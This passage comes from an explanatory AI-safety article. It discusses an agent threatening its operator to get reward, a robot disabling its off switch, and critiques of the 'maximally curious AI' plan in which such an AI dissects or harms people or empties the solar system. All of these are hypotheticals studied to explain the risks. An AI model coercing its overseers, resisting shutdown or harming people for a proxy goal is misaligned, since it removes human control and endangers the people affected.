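The agent might also threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. They reply that the operator could do nothing after leaving, so the threat would not be credible. This reply addresses open threats, but not cases where the operator carries out a harmful plan without realising it is harmful. For those cases, the design relies on the agent having nothing to gain from events after the episode.

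The guarantee applies only in the limit, and the paper offers informal arguments for the period before that. It suggests that the agent would learn early on that opening the door ends its reward, well before it knew enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a later version, draws the same conclusion. No computer could run the full algorithm.

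### Would a maximally curious AI keep people around?

When Elon Musk launched the AI company xAI in 2023, he proposed strengthening AI's curiosity instead of limiting it. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) quotes him as saying that a maximally curious AI trying to understand the universe would be "pro-humanity" because humanity is more interesting than its absence, and that Earth is "vastly more interesting than Mars". He preferred this to programming morality into an AI because someone would have to decide whose morality to use. xAI has described its mission as advancing our collective understanding of the universe, but this does not show which rewards it uses to train its systems.

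Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, replied that being interested in something does not mean treating it well. He wrote that scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find human suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people, learn the general principles and then study simulations that take few resources to run.

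Musk's argument would require an agent that gives enough weight to future information. Suppose, with invented numbers, that watching humanity yields 1 bit per step indefinitely, while a destructive experiment yields 50 bits at once and nothing afterwards. With a discount factor of γ, watching is worth 1/(1 − γ) bits, so an agent rewarded for information gain leaves humanity alone only if γ is above 0.98. People are safer with a high γ in this example, although a high γ led the robot to disable its off switch in the earlier one.

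But if watching yields less over time, even a patient agent may eventually prefer the experiment. How fast the gain falls depends on what the agent is rewarded for. A reward for seeing new events could continue, because people keep producing them, but a reward for learning fixed rules would fade as the agent came to understand how people behave. The calculation also assumes that the agent has nothing more informative to do with the space and materials that people use.

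Alexander also doubts that anyone could give an AI the intended kind of curiosity. Training rewards behaviour that looks curious, and many objectives could produce the same behaviour during training. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might explore jungles and distant moons at first, then destroy everything, because an empty solar system is easy to know completely. An AI attracted to complexity might replace people with random noise.

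An agent rewarded for surprisal would be drawn to random noise, while one rewarded for certainty would prefer an empty solar system. Rewarding information gain about fixed rules avoids the attraction to noise and does not directly reward emptiness, but the agent could still run harmful experiments. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity are satisfied unusually well by something boring. Viteri and colleagues later gave a three-state example in which the agent is rewarded for visiting varied states. Every optimal policy goes at random to a state that reveals nothing about the unknown and stays there.

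*Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, another forum post, points out that people often value truth because it helps them achieve something else. Maximising curiosity removes that purpose, and with it a reason to prefer useful knowledge to useless knowledge.

Alexander calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI, but not a sufficient plan for making one safe. He would first build an AI that follows orders. Musk could then tell it to be maximally curious, and tell it to stop if it started dissecting people.
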